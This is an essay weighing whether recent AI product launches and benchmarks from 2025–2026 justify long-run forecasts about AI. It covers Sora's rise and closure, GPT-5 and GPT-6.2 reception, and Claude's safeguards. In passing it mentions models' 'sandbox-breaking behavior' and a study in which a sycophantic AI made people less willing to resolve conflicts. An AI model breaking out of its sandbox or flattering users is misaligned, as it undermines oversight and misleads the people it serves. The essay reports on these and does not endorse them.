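# Forecasting AI's long-run effects from recent product trends: the arguments for and against

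## The inference from today's products to AI's long-run effects

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will eventually affect economies and daily life often start from products such as chatbots, coding assistants and video generators. Most people encounter AI through these products, which leave a public record of reviews, test scores, user counts and sales. Forecasters extrapolate from the past year or two of this record, sometimes by decades. The *product trajectory* they extend is the change over time in how good released AI products seem, how much people use them and what they earn.

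People who reason this way reach opposite conclusions from the same months of news. On 10 November 2026, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that has a panel of experts assess the field every five years, published its third report. The panel wrote that scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more computing power and data, had powered the main advances since 2021 but was running short of fresh, high-quality data, and that the computing for the largest models cost too much. It also wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way", a line that Constantin (2026) put at the top of a news account, *Stanford AI100 report*. A reader could easily infer a plateau from that. On the same day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its own outlook. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that 2027 would probably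 bring AI so good at research that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI.

The panel pointed to national economic data and companies' returns, where it found little trace of AI. Lifland and colleagues relied most on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. The two groups differ less sharply than the headlines suggest. In *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, Smith (2026) lists among the panel's takeaways the expectation that the next five years will surprise people as much as the last five did, if the pace holds.

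A single product can provide evidence for both views. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, most of the user feedback collected by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* was negative, and nobody who tried the model at the media company Every switched back to it. But the same model was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

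### Models and products

People use AI models only through products. A model is a very large set of numbers, adjusted by training, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A product is what a company builds around a model and offers to people. It may be an app or a paid connection for other software, and it has a price, rules and a manner of speaking. *Capability* means what a model can do with suitable tools, time and computing power, whether or not any product offers it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date.

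Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are different products with the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Users who see such an answer may therefore mistake the older model's abilities for the new one's. The filters can also change when the model's capability does not. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, so part of the improvement a user would notice came from a looser filter.

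Price and speed are also choices. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 12 cents. An optional fast mode produces text up to two and a half times as quickly at double the price. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* notes that the company recommends a different model, Opus 5.5, for everyday coding and office work, and Fable for harder technical jobs. Many customers will therefore form their impression of AI from a model that its maker does not consider its strongest.

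Companies also ration use. The computer scientist Newport reported in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that when OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 launched, subscribers on the $20 monthly plan could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month, and OpenAI sold more videos at higher resolution for $200. Products also vary in personality, meaning how talkative, deferential or blunt they are. In a message at the release of the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said their intelligence was extraordinary but conceded that the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with".

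Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, treat turning a model into a product as a separate task with five difficulties: cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface. A company with a very capable model can still fail at any of them.

A company can also withhold a model for a time, which can distort trends based on public releases. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with one jump, but that the trend bends upward once the companies' unreleased models are included.

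### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, the best scores rose from 60% to nearly 100%, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). A benchmark with scores this close to the maximum is *saturated*. The next model may be much better, but the benchmark can barely register the improvement.

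*Computing power*, or compute, is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. At the lower rate, it grows 64-fold in three years.

*Pre-training* is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. Researchers measure its prediction errors as *loss*, and lower is better. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its loss on that word is 3 bits. If the probability was one in four, the loss is 2 bits.

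*Later training* (or post-training) shapes the pre-trained model for use. One kind, reinforcement learning, works by trial and reward. The model might attempt a mathematics problem eight times and get it right twice. The training then makes the steps that led to those two answers more likely. Companies use this method to train models to reason in written steps before answering. To multiply 17 by 24, such a model may first produce 340 and 68 and then add them to get 408. The extra steps take more computing power each time someone uses the model.

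Training after pre-training can add substantially to a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In *Straight lines on graphs*, the METR researcher joelbkr informally suggests that pre-training improves performance on nearly everything, while later training targets particular kinds of problem, because practice environments are expensive to build and the skills transfer imperfectly. If so, a product can improve quickly at programming while its prose does not improve, and programmers and novelists will report different trends.

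*Exponential growth* is growth by a constant factor in each equal period, and the *doubling time* is how long the growing quantity takes to double. Seven doublings multiply a quantity by 128. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks the standard charts overstate what AI does in real work, but grants that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. That takes a little over four years if the doubling time is seven months, and under two years if it is three.

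A *logistic curve* is S-shaped. It starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, successive values might run roughly 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91. An exponential with the same start would run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and keep doubling, far past 100. An observer with slightly noisy data could not tell the two curves apart from the first four values.

### Three premises

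With these terms the inference from products to long-run effects can be set out in full. It needs three premises:

1. Product quality, engagement and revenue show what AI can do.
2. The recent trend in them will continue in the same form.
3. The long-run effects follow from the extended trend.

The first premise uses observable facts about products, such as engagement and revenue, as *indicators* of capability, which nobody can measure directly. Engagement means how many people use a product, how often and for how long. Revenue figures are usually annualised, meaning that a company's current rate of income is multiplied up to a full year, so $100 million in one month becomes $1.2 billion.

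The second premise is an *extrapolation*, which extends a pattern in past data beyond the range of the data. The words "in the same form" matter because a forecaster who sees an exponential will project the same figures differently from one who sees the lower half of a logistic curve. Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Defenders of extrapolation appeal to experience. In joelbkr's account, people come to trust straight-line forecasts after noticing that the lines predicted events better than their own guesses had. He presents his essay mostly as an illustration and offers little direct proof.

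The third premise extends the forecast from AI itself to its effects on jobs, economic growth, politics or mental health. It often goes unstated, perhaps because the effects of dramatic advances in AI seem too obvious to need an argument.

A forecaster can avoid one premise by using other evidence. Lifland and colleagues partly avoid the first premise, since they rely on figures from inside Anthropic as well as on what the public can buy, but they keep the second. One of their methods extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line and predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Another exponentially extends the speed-up that AI developers report in their own work and predicts one in mid-2028.

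### Three conclusions

Some people infer from disappointing products that AI is levelling off. Newport took OpenAI's launch of the Sora app, a TikTok-like feed of generated video, as a sign that the company had found its technology less powerful than it had hoped. Others drew a similar lesson from GPT-5, which disappointed many users in 2025. On this view, AI will be a useful technology with moderate long-run effects.

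Others expect enormous change soon because recent growth has been steep. They argue that if test scores or the length of the tasks AI can complete keep doubling every few months, AI will soon do most of what skilled workers do. Similarly, a company whose revenue triples every year will have 81 times as much revenue in four years. They see the years when products go from amusing to indispensable as the early part of a transformation.

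A third group expects AI to repeat the harms of social media on a larger scale, because AI video feeds such as Sora and Meta's Vibes (Fortune, 2025) and chatbots that flatter their users seem meant to compete for attention in the same way. In one experiment in the AI100 report, summarised in Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), talking to an AI designed to agree with them made people less willing to settle conflicts, and they preferred its answers.

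The first two conclusions are about how far and how fast AI will advance, and they differ largely because they are extrapolated from different indicators. The social media argument is an extrapolation from the character of the products and could hold whether capability rises or stalls.

### Near-term and long-run forecasts

All three premises become harder to defend as the forecast reaches further ahead, because uncertainty about the growth rate compounds. The doubling times that joelbkr gives for AI capabilities range from three to seven months. After one year, the faster rate yields a 16-fold increase and the slower one a little over threefold. After five years, the increases are about a million-fold and 380-fold. A planner could work with the one-year range, but the five-year range is nearly meaningless, even if growth stays exponential.

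The tasks AI performs will also change. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that for tasks AI already performs with some minimal competence, extending a trend is often more reliable than estimating how hard the task is. Tasks that AI cannot yet do have hardly any trend to extend, and he expects most future economic gains to come from them. For forecasts beyond a few years, he would therefore estimate the difficulty of tasks from things like the computing power of the human brain and the supply of training data. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used this kind of reasoning to predict human-level AI in 2029. But estimates of the brain's computing power, as Sarma and colleagues point out, differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in the assumptions can move the predicted date by decades.

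Forecasts for different horizons often concern different events, too. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it appears in widespread products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, so it is poor evidence for the actual delay, but it does show that a forecast for one event is an unreliable guide to the date of the other.

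Someone can therefore consistently expect little from AI in the next few years and a great deal in the decades after them. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* calls predictions of massive change within a few years unrealistic, then argues that the long-term effect could be very large. A poor year for AI products would be evidence for the first opinion but almost no evidence against the second.

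## What companies' product choices reveal about their technology

AI companies use their models for months before the public can, so outsiders sometimes look for clues about unreleased technology in what a company decides to sell. Talk is cheap, while a launch takes money and staff. Newport reasoned this way in October 2025, shortly after OpenAI released the Sora app. His argument has four steps:

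1. A company that expected its technology soon to run large parts of the economy would not launch a video feed to sell advertising, or plan erotica for adult users.
2. OpenAI did these things.
3. So OpenAI no longer expects its technology to do this.
4. So the technology is weaker than OpenAI promised.

Newport was referring to a promise in Altman's 2021 essay, which predicted that software able to think and learn would do more and more of people's work. He saw the release of Sora as the evidence, so he thought it somewhat beside the point whether Sora would last.

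The argument has two separate inferences. Steps 1 to 3 go from what a company does to what it believes about its technology, and step 4 goes from that belief to a conclusion about the technology itself. Either inference can be wrong even if the other is right. A company might launch a silly app while still confident in its technology, or lose confidence in a technology that was about to improve.

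### What OpenAI actually did

Step 2 is only partly accurate. In OpenAI's launch announcement of 30 September 2025, *Sora 2 is here*, the Sora team wrote that its only current plan for making money was to let users pay for extra videos when demand exceeded the available computing power. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said that many users were making joke videos for three friends, and that no advertising could cover the cost of that. He did think that some good form of advertising for Sora probably existed, and AP (2026) later described the app as a bid for attention "and potentially advertising dollars". But OpenAI sold videos, giving users 30 free a day and charging $4 for ten more, according to Engadget's *OpenAI now sells extra Sora credits for $4*.

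In October 2025, Altman announced OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

Newport's argument can still hold without the point about advertising. *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, a long commentary on the launch, includes a version from the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that doesn't mention advertising. He asked why OpenAI would spend staff time and intellectual energy on Sora if it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, within the current US presidency. His version is harder to answer because skilled staff are scarce and the presidency ends soon, in January 2029.

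### From conduct to belief

A user made a similar jibe, contrasting Altman's talk of needing trillions of dollars to cure cancer with the launch of AI "slop", meaning low-quality content that AI produces in bulk. *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods* (Griffin, 2025) quotes Altman's reply that "we do mostly need the capital for build AI that can do science" and that almost all of OpenAI's research effort was going into AGI. He added that it was also nice to show people new products, make them smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". He mentions the money last and only as a hope, which is weaker than claiming that Sora pays for computing power.

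The Sora app failed as a source of funds. Users spent $2.1 million on in-app purchases over its lifetime, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI discontinues Sora* (2026). That would have covered about two days of Sora's costs, which were about $1 million a day according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. Some people may also have kept a ChatGPT subscription for Sora, but Altman already knew in October 2025 that the videos were expensive and that OpenAI had not worked out how to charge for them.

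Altman also defended Sora as useful research. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he bet that good world models, systems that learn how physical scenes unfold, would matter more to AGI than people thought. He also said that Sora would take only a small share of OpenAI's computing power, and that when chips ran short, research almost always got them before products.

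Several less flattering explanations also fit a company that expects to transform the economy. One is that OpenAI's decisions don't all reflect a single view. Altman told Stratechery that he was spending most of his time on infrastructure and had handed products to Fidji Simo, a recent arrival. He compared the company to an investor backing a series of internal start-ups, with Sora as an example. An investor who backs one entertainment start-up has not given up on the others. But the comparison is imperfect, because Altman said in the same interview that OpenAI turned down dozens of product ideas to do a very small number well, and Sora was one of the few it chose.

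A company that needs enormous sums may also release popular new apps to attract investors, whatever it thinks of its models. Griffin argues that the industry's grand promises were a plea for funding. If so, neither the promises nor the products reliably show what companies believe. Companies might release apps as a hedge, too, since executives who put the chance of transformation at 70% would still want a business that could survive without it.

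Newport bases his argument on OpenAI's video app and leaves out the much larger infrastructure deals the company was signing in the same weeks. Those deals were worth about a trillion dollars, according to a Financial Times estimate cited by Altman's interviewer at Stratechery. Altman told a16z that he would not be building so aggressively if today's model were all he had. If a company's conduct reveals its beliefs, the deals have to count as well, and they suggest confidence. They should count for somewhat less than their full value, though, because OpenAI expected its partners to cover some of the cost before its own revenue arrived.

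It is also unclear how far the belief Newport inferred differs from what Altman was saying in public. Newport concluded that the technology was very powerful but could not "deliver a new world all at once". Altman told a16z that AGI would arrive, that the world would change less than people imagined, and that the process would be more continuous than he had once thought. He also predicted that models would be making important scientific discoveries within two years. All of these views are compatible with launching Sora.

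### From belief to fact

If OpenAI's leaders really had lost confidence, that would be some evidence about the technology, because they see models before anyone outside the company does. Altman puts their head start at a year or two.

But the leaders of AI companies often misjudge their own technology. Altman admits that ChatGPT did far better than he expected. After OpenAI found that language models reliably improve as they get larger, he assumed it would never be so lucky again, but it then found that models could learn to reason. He may also have misjudged OpenAI's prospects around the time Sora launched. In TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, from spring 2026, he said that three or six months earlier he had not expected OpenAI to be where it was by then, with something very big about to happen in its next models. Sora had launched roughly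 six months earlier. If he was telling the truth, Newport could have been right that OpenAI's hopes for the near future had shrunk, even though its technology was about to improve. However, Altman had an obvious interest in sounding excited, since OpenAI was reportedly considering a stock-market listing.

Evidence about the models themselves avoids this problem. Griffin used such evidence to argue that GPT-5 was weak and that adding more data and computers alone no longer brought large gains. Later models do not fit that argument well. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman, the company's president, told Kantrowitz about a physicist who had been stuck on a problem for some time until an OpenAI model solved it in 12 hours. He added that OpenAI already saw a way to build much better models during 2026. The models did not stall after October 2025, but Newport's narrower claim, that they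 would not remake the world all at once, did not predict a stall.

### Slop as a sign of capability

Masley (2025), in *Slop implies capability*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same app, without guessing at anyone's beliefs. His favourite Sora video, though worthless as entertainment, shows a horse riding on skateboards, and its hooves move in a way that makes sense. The model learned rough rules about horses, skateboards and gravity from an enormous amount of video, without anyone writing them in. He argues that a method with this remarkable ability can probably find useful patterns elsewhere, for example in weather forecasting.

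According to OpenAI's announcement, when a basketball player missed a shot in earlier video models, the ball might jump into the hoop anyway because the model distorted the scene to satisfy the request. In Sora 2, the ball bounces off the backboard. This improvement is better evidence for Masley's argument than the app's popularity, since people may like a video whose physics is wrong.

A reader commented beneath the essay that approximate and exact tasks are different. A vast number of drawings will satisfy someone who asks for a crab, but an equation may have exactly one solution, and a nearly right answer is wrong. The reader did not deny that AI could do exact work, but argued that skill at approximate tasks doesn't guarantee it. This seems correct, and it limits the argument, because an engineer can't tolerate small errors in a load calculation the way viewers tolerate a slightly odd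 hoof. Weather forecasting, Masley's own example, is somewhere in between, since a forecast can be useful without being exact.

Masley also assumed that success in video is evidence about chatbots, because both rely on the transformer, a design that learns patterns from very large amounts of data. Brockman's account weakens this assumption. He told Kantrowitz that Sora was on "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models and that OpenAI built the two in very different ways. The physics result shows that AI can do exact work, but because it came from the GPT branch, it does not show that anyone could have predicted this from Sora. Brockman does agree with Masley's broader point. In his experience, almost any mathematically sound idea in deep learning, the general method behind both branches, starts to give fairly good results.

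### The rise and closure of the app

Sora topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Altman said that more than 30% of active users were making videos in its first days, compared with the 1% of users that an old rule of thumb predicts will create content on an online platform.

Sora declined nearly as quickly as it had grown. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* (2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Appfigures of 2.5 million downloads in October 2025, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. Ubergizmo puts the peak at about 3.3 million and the February figure at roughly 1.1 million. Downloads don't show how many people keep using an app, but the Journal's user figures also fell, from about a million to about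 500,000.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced it would close the Sora app. According to CNN (2026), the company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs, and that the Sora researchers would continue to work on simulating the physical world, now for robotics. Disney had agreed in December to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters for Sora, but the deal collapsed before any money was paid. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its plans for erotica on hold indefinitely in the same week.

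Newport was right that the cost of making videos was a major threat to the app. But OpenAI dropped both of the products he had complained about. One would expect it to have sold more such products if it had settled for selling distraction because its technology could do no better. Simo told staff to pause "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The company did continue testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

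A company that thought powerful AI was close would want to move computing power from joke videos to its best models. Altman gave this reason for closing Sora, telling TheWrap that OpenAI needed to concentrate on "automated researchers and companies". But an ordinary software business would also have closed an expensive, shrinking app. In *AI plot twist*, Oreskovic (2026) lists the explanations circulating at the time, including running costs, legal risk and a coming stock-market listing, and says OpenAI probably wouldn't have dropped Sora so fast if it had seen much potential in it. The Decoder's summary gives competition from Anthropic as the deciding factor.

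Sora's closure hardly affects Masley's case, because a model does not become less capable when people stop downloading an app. He had counted Sora's place at the top of the charts in his favor, but acknowledged that it might be temporary.

*Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* gave the best forecast of the Sora app's fate, and it did so without relying on a view about AI progress. It called the video generator excellent but doubted that many people would want a social network of ten-second AI clips once the novelty wore off. It predicted that the app would fade like the social networks Google+ and Clubhouse, only faster.

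### A worked likelihood ratio

Some invented numbers help show how much the launch should have changed anyone's mind. A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the hypothesis's earlier odds by this ratio gives its new odds.

OpenAI's launch of Sora, an entertainment app, is evidence about whether the company expected in autumn 2025 that its technology would transform the economy within a few years. Suppose the chance of such a launch was 30% if OpenAI expected this and 50% if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so someone who started at even odds would move to odds of 0.6 to 1, or a probability of about 38%, that OpenAI expected transformation.

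Newport's first step implies a much lower figure than 30%. If a company that expected transformation would launch such an app only 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.04 and the probability falls from 50% to about 4%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about this number. There are reasons to put it well above 2%, since internal start-ups, investors and hedging could each lead such a company to launch the app anyway.

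The closure is also evidence. Suppose that, after launching the app, OpenAI had a 60% chance of dropping it within six months if the company expected AI to be transformative, and a 40% chance if it did not. The closure would then be 1.5 times as likely if OpenAI expected transformation, which raises the odds that it did from 0.6 to 0.9, a probability of about 47%. With these numbers, the launch and the closure almost cancel out as evidence.

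Even if the Sora launch indicates what OpenAI expected of its technology, OpenAI could be wrong. Suppose the technology has a 60% chance of transforming the economy if OpenAI expected this in 2025 and a 30% chance if it did not. At even odds about OpenAI's expectations, the chance of transformation before the launch is 45%. After the launch it is about 41%, or 31% with Newport's lower figure. Concluding from the launch that the technology is almost certainly weak requires assuming both that confident companies almost never make such apps and that their executives are almost never wrong about what they are building.

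## Product quality as a measure of what AI can do

People who use a chatbot every day can judge the technology for themselves instead of guessing what its maker's executives believe. If a new version seems no better than the old one, they may reasonably suspect that AI has stopped improving. That inference holds only if a product's apparent quality closely tracks the capability of the best models, and often it doesn't. Two OpenAI launches, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, disappointed many users while other measurements showed large gains. Those users weren't simply mistaken, since tests miss much of what makes a tool useful.

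### What stands between a model and an impression of it

A person may judge how good AI has become from ChatGPT's answers, but those answers depend partly on what the person pays. When GPT-6.2 reached ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, only subscribers on four paid plans got it, and OpenAI gave no date for the Free and Go plans, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026). Companies have a strong reason to give most people a model that is cheap to run. In *GPT-5*, thezvi quotes Altman's explanation that OpenAI could have built another giant model in 2025, but was short of chips and would have disappointed the many people who wanted to use it, so it aimed for a smart model that cost little to run.

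The quality of an answer also depends on which model the product uses. OpenAI gave the single name GPT-5 to a system that combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a *router*, a program that decides from the conversation which of them should answer. The router malfunctioned at launch, and users could not see which model they were getting. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* counts this lack of openness among OpenAI's mistakes. Two people could ask "GPT-5" the same question on the same day and get answers of quite different quality.

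Professional testers can also judge a product by a version that isn't the company's most capable. According to Futurism's *Evidence Grows That GPT-5 Is a Bit of a Dud*, Kapoor told Wired that other models mostly beat GPT-5 in his team's tests, although a benchmark run that cost $400 with Anthropic's Opus 4.1 cost only $30 with GPT-5. thezvi objects that this verdict applied to the version meant for ordinary users, and that GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro were the best models of their kind.

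Usage limits push people towards weaker models. Tangermann's *GPT-5 Users Say It Seriously Sucks* describes a popular Reddit post about GPT-5 whose author complained that Plus subscribers were hitting their limits within an hour. In 2026 one user called GPT-6.2 Astra by far the smartest model he had worked with, but it used up his $20 allowance so quickly that he kept a rival, Opus 5.5, for everyday coding.

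A model's personality also affects how users judge it. Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that within days of GPT-5's release, more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back the older GPT-4o. Many missed its warm and flattering manner. OpenAI restored the old models for paying customers and made GPT-5 friendlier, which changed how its answers sounded but presumably not what it could work out. But some complaints about style concern a skill, such as writing. Altman admitted in January 2026 that OpenAI had "screwed that up" with GPT-5.2's writing, according to Geo.tv's *Sam Altman admits performance decline in GPT-5.2* (2026). The company had limited capacity and chose to put reasoning and coding first.

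Some abilities never reach the public, or reach it late. OpenAI was assessing GPT-6 Astra for dangerous hacking ability in August 2026, launched it in September, and let a limited set of organisations use it before ordinary subscribers. Safeguards also hide abilities. When OpenAI tested models with attempts to trick them into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A user who made only such requests would find the newer model less helpful.

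Users judge a model partly against their expectations, which version names strongly influence. In February 2025 Altman said that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be similar to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that OpenAI had already built the model people expected to be called GPT-5. That model was much larger than GPT-4 but performed disappointingly, and OpenAI released it that month as GPT-4.5. The newsletter also argues that the name GPT-5 should have gone to o1, the reasoning model of September 2024, which was a dramatic improvement. If OpenAI had used that name for o1, people would have placed the leap a year earlier, even though the models and their order would have been the same.

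Frequent releases have a similar effect. Obsolete points out that GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and that many early ChatGPT users moved to it straight from GPT-3.5. Since then, rival companies have released models almost monthly. A 25-fold gain on some measure of capability is startling in one release, but if it is spread evenly over eight, each model scores only about 1.5 times as high as the one before, and people compare it with last month's best.

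Finally, people's questions may be too easy to show how much models have improved. thezvi observes that a simple question often has a more or less correct answer, and that models can only get gradually closer to it. Suppose, hypothetically, that an old and a new model both answer the same 95% of a person's questions well. On the remaining 5%, the old model succeeds a fifth of the time and the new one three-fifths. The new model succeeds three times as often on the hard questions, but the person's overall success rate rises only from 96% to 98%. Altman may have had this in mind in 2025 when he said that chatbots were not going to get much better but that AI models were still improving rapidly.

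### GPT-5 and the plateau debate

After GPT-5 came out, New Scientist wrote that its modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote two days after the launch that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Users complained about short answers, tight limits and the sudden loss of models they relied on.

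Newport gave a technical explanation for the disappointment. He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were great leaps because OpenAI had made its models bigger and pre-trained them on more text. Some time after GPT-4, the companies found that making models even bigger brought smaller and smaller gains, and from about autumn 2024 they put their effort into later training. He compared pre-training to building a car and later training to souping it up. He thought later training had raised scores on specific benchmarks without bringing similar leaps in practical ability, so the AI people were already using might be about as good as it would get for a while.

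The best evidence for the step about pre-training was GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had used far more computing power on it than on GPT-4 and gained little from it. For the step about practical ability, Newport quoted Marcus, who said he did not hear many companies calling 2025's models a lot more useful than 2024's. This is much weaker evidence because it is an impression gathered from conversations.

In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted part of this but drew a different conclusion. He agreed that companies could not reach much stronger systems by scaling alone, and that much bigger models brought customers diminishing returns. But he thought OpenAI had set itself an impossible task, because GPT-5 had to look like a step towards AGI and also be cheap enough to serve the whole world. He took the launch as a sign that AI was on a "somewhat more traditional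 technological path", where price and product design matter as well as raw performance and many small improvements add up. He expected steady progress with no clear barriers for the next 6 to 18 months, and thought GPT-5 had weakened the case for an explosive takeoff in ability.

In Lambert's reading, the size of the step depends on the starting point. When Obsolete asked the New Scientist journalist which benchmarks showed a smaller gain than before, he named MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and HumanEval, a coding test. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. After GPT-4, however, no model could gain more than 14 points on MMLU, so a second 42-point jump was impossible. On HumanEval, GPT-5 cut the share of failures from 33% to 6.6%, a fivefold reduction, although its score rose by less than GPT-4's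 had. Gains were larger on tests with more room for improvement, such as SWE-bench Verified, where a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

Epoch AI compared the generations by their *time horizon*, a measure with no maximum score. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Obsolete concedes that the smaller second jump suggests a relative slowdown. But GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, while GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3. The time horizon therefore doubled every 6.6 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the rate of progress did not slow. By this measure, Altman roughly kept his promise of a similar leap, but his customers could not feel it because they had been using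 o3 for months.

Epoch's comparison has limits that matter for Newport's argument. Its researchers also compared benchmark scores, but they picked tests that the older model in each pair had struggled with, which made large gains more likely. They describe the exercise as naive and subjective. More importantly, the time horizons come from software tasks, and the most striking benchmark gains were in programming and mathematics, where companies had concentrated their later training. The figures therefore show that progress had not become small, but it may have been concentrated in those areas.

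Later events have gone against the stronger version of Newport's case. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Gains also spread beyond mathematics and code. On Ember-0, a robotics benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41%, up from a previous best of 20%. Newport's point about unevenness has held up better than his point about a plateau. Altman's admission about GPT-5.2's prose came five months after the essay, and reviewers were still making the same complaint about OpenAI's models in November 2026.

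### GPT-6.2 and the cyber range

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. The 30-person team at Every, which had tried Astra before its release, found it a real step back for writing and said it stopped too soon on large coding projects. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that other early testers described unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and confusing summaries. One said a coding project ran worse after days of attempted improvements. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (2026) called the debut "lackluster" and linked it to a stall in OpenAI's revenue.

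People with very hard problems were much happier with Astra. It finished a mathematics project that one user had spent two months on with Opus 5.5. thezvi described the model as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom" because it could solve extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what the user wanted.

Some of the improvement was also hard for subscribers to notice. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*. Businesses that pay by the token see that saving on their bills, but subscribers on a flat monthly plan see only a more generous usage limit.

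The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest *cyber range* on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one, Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

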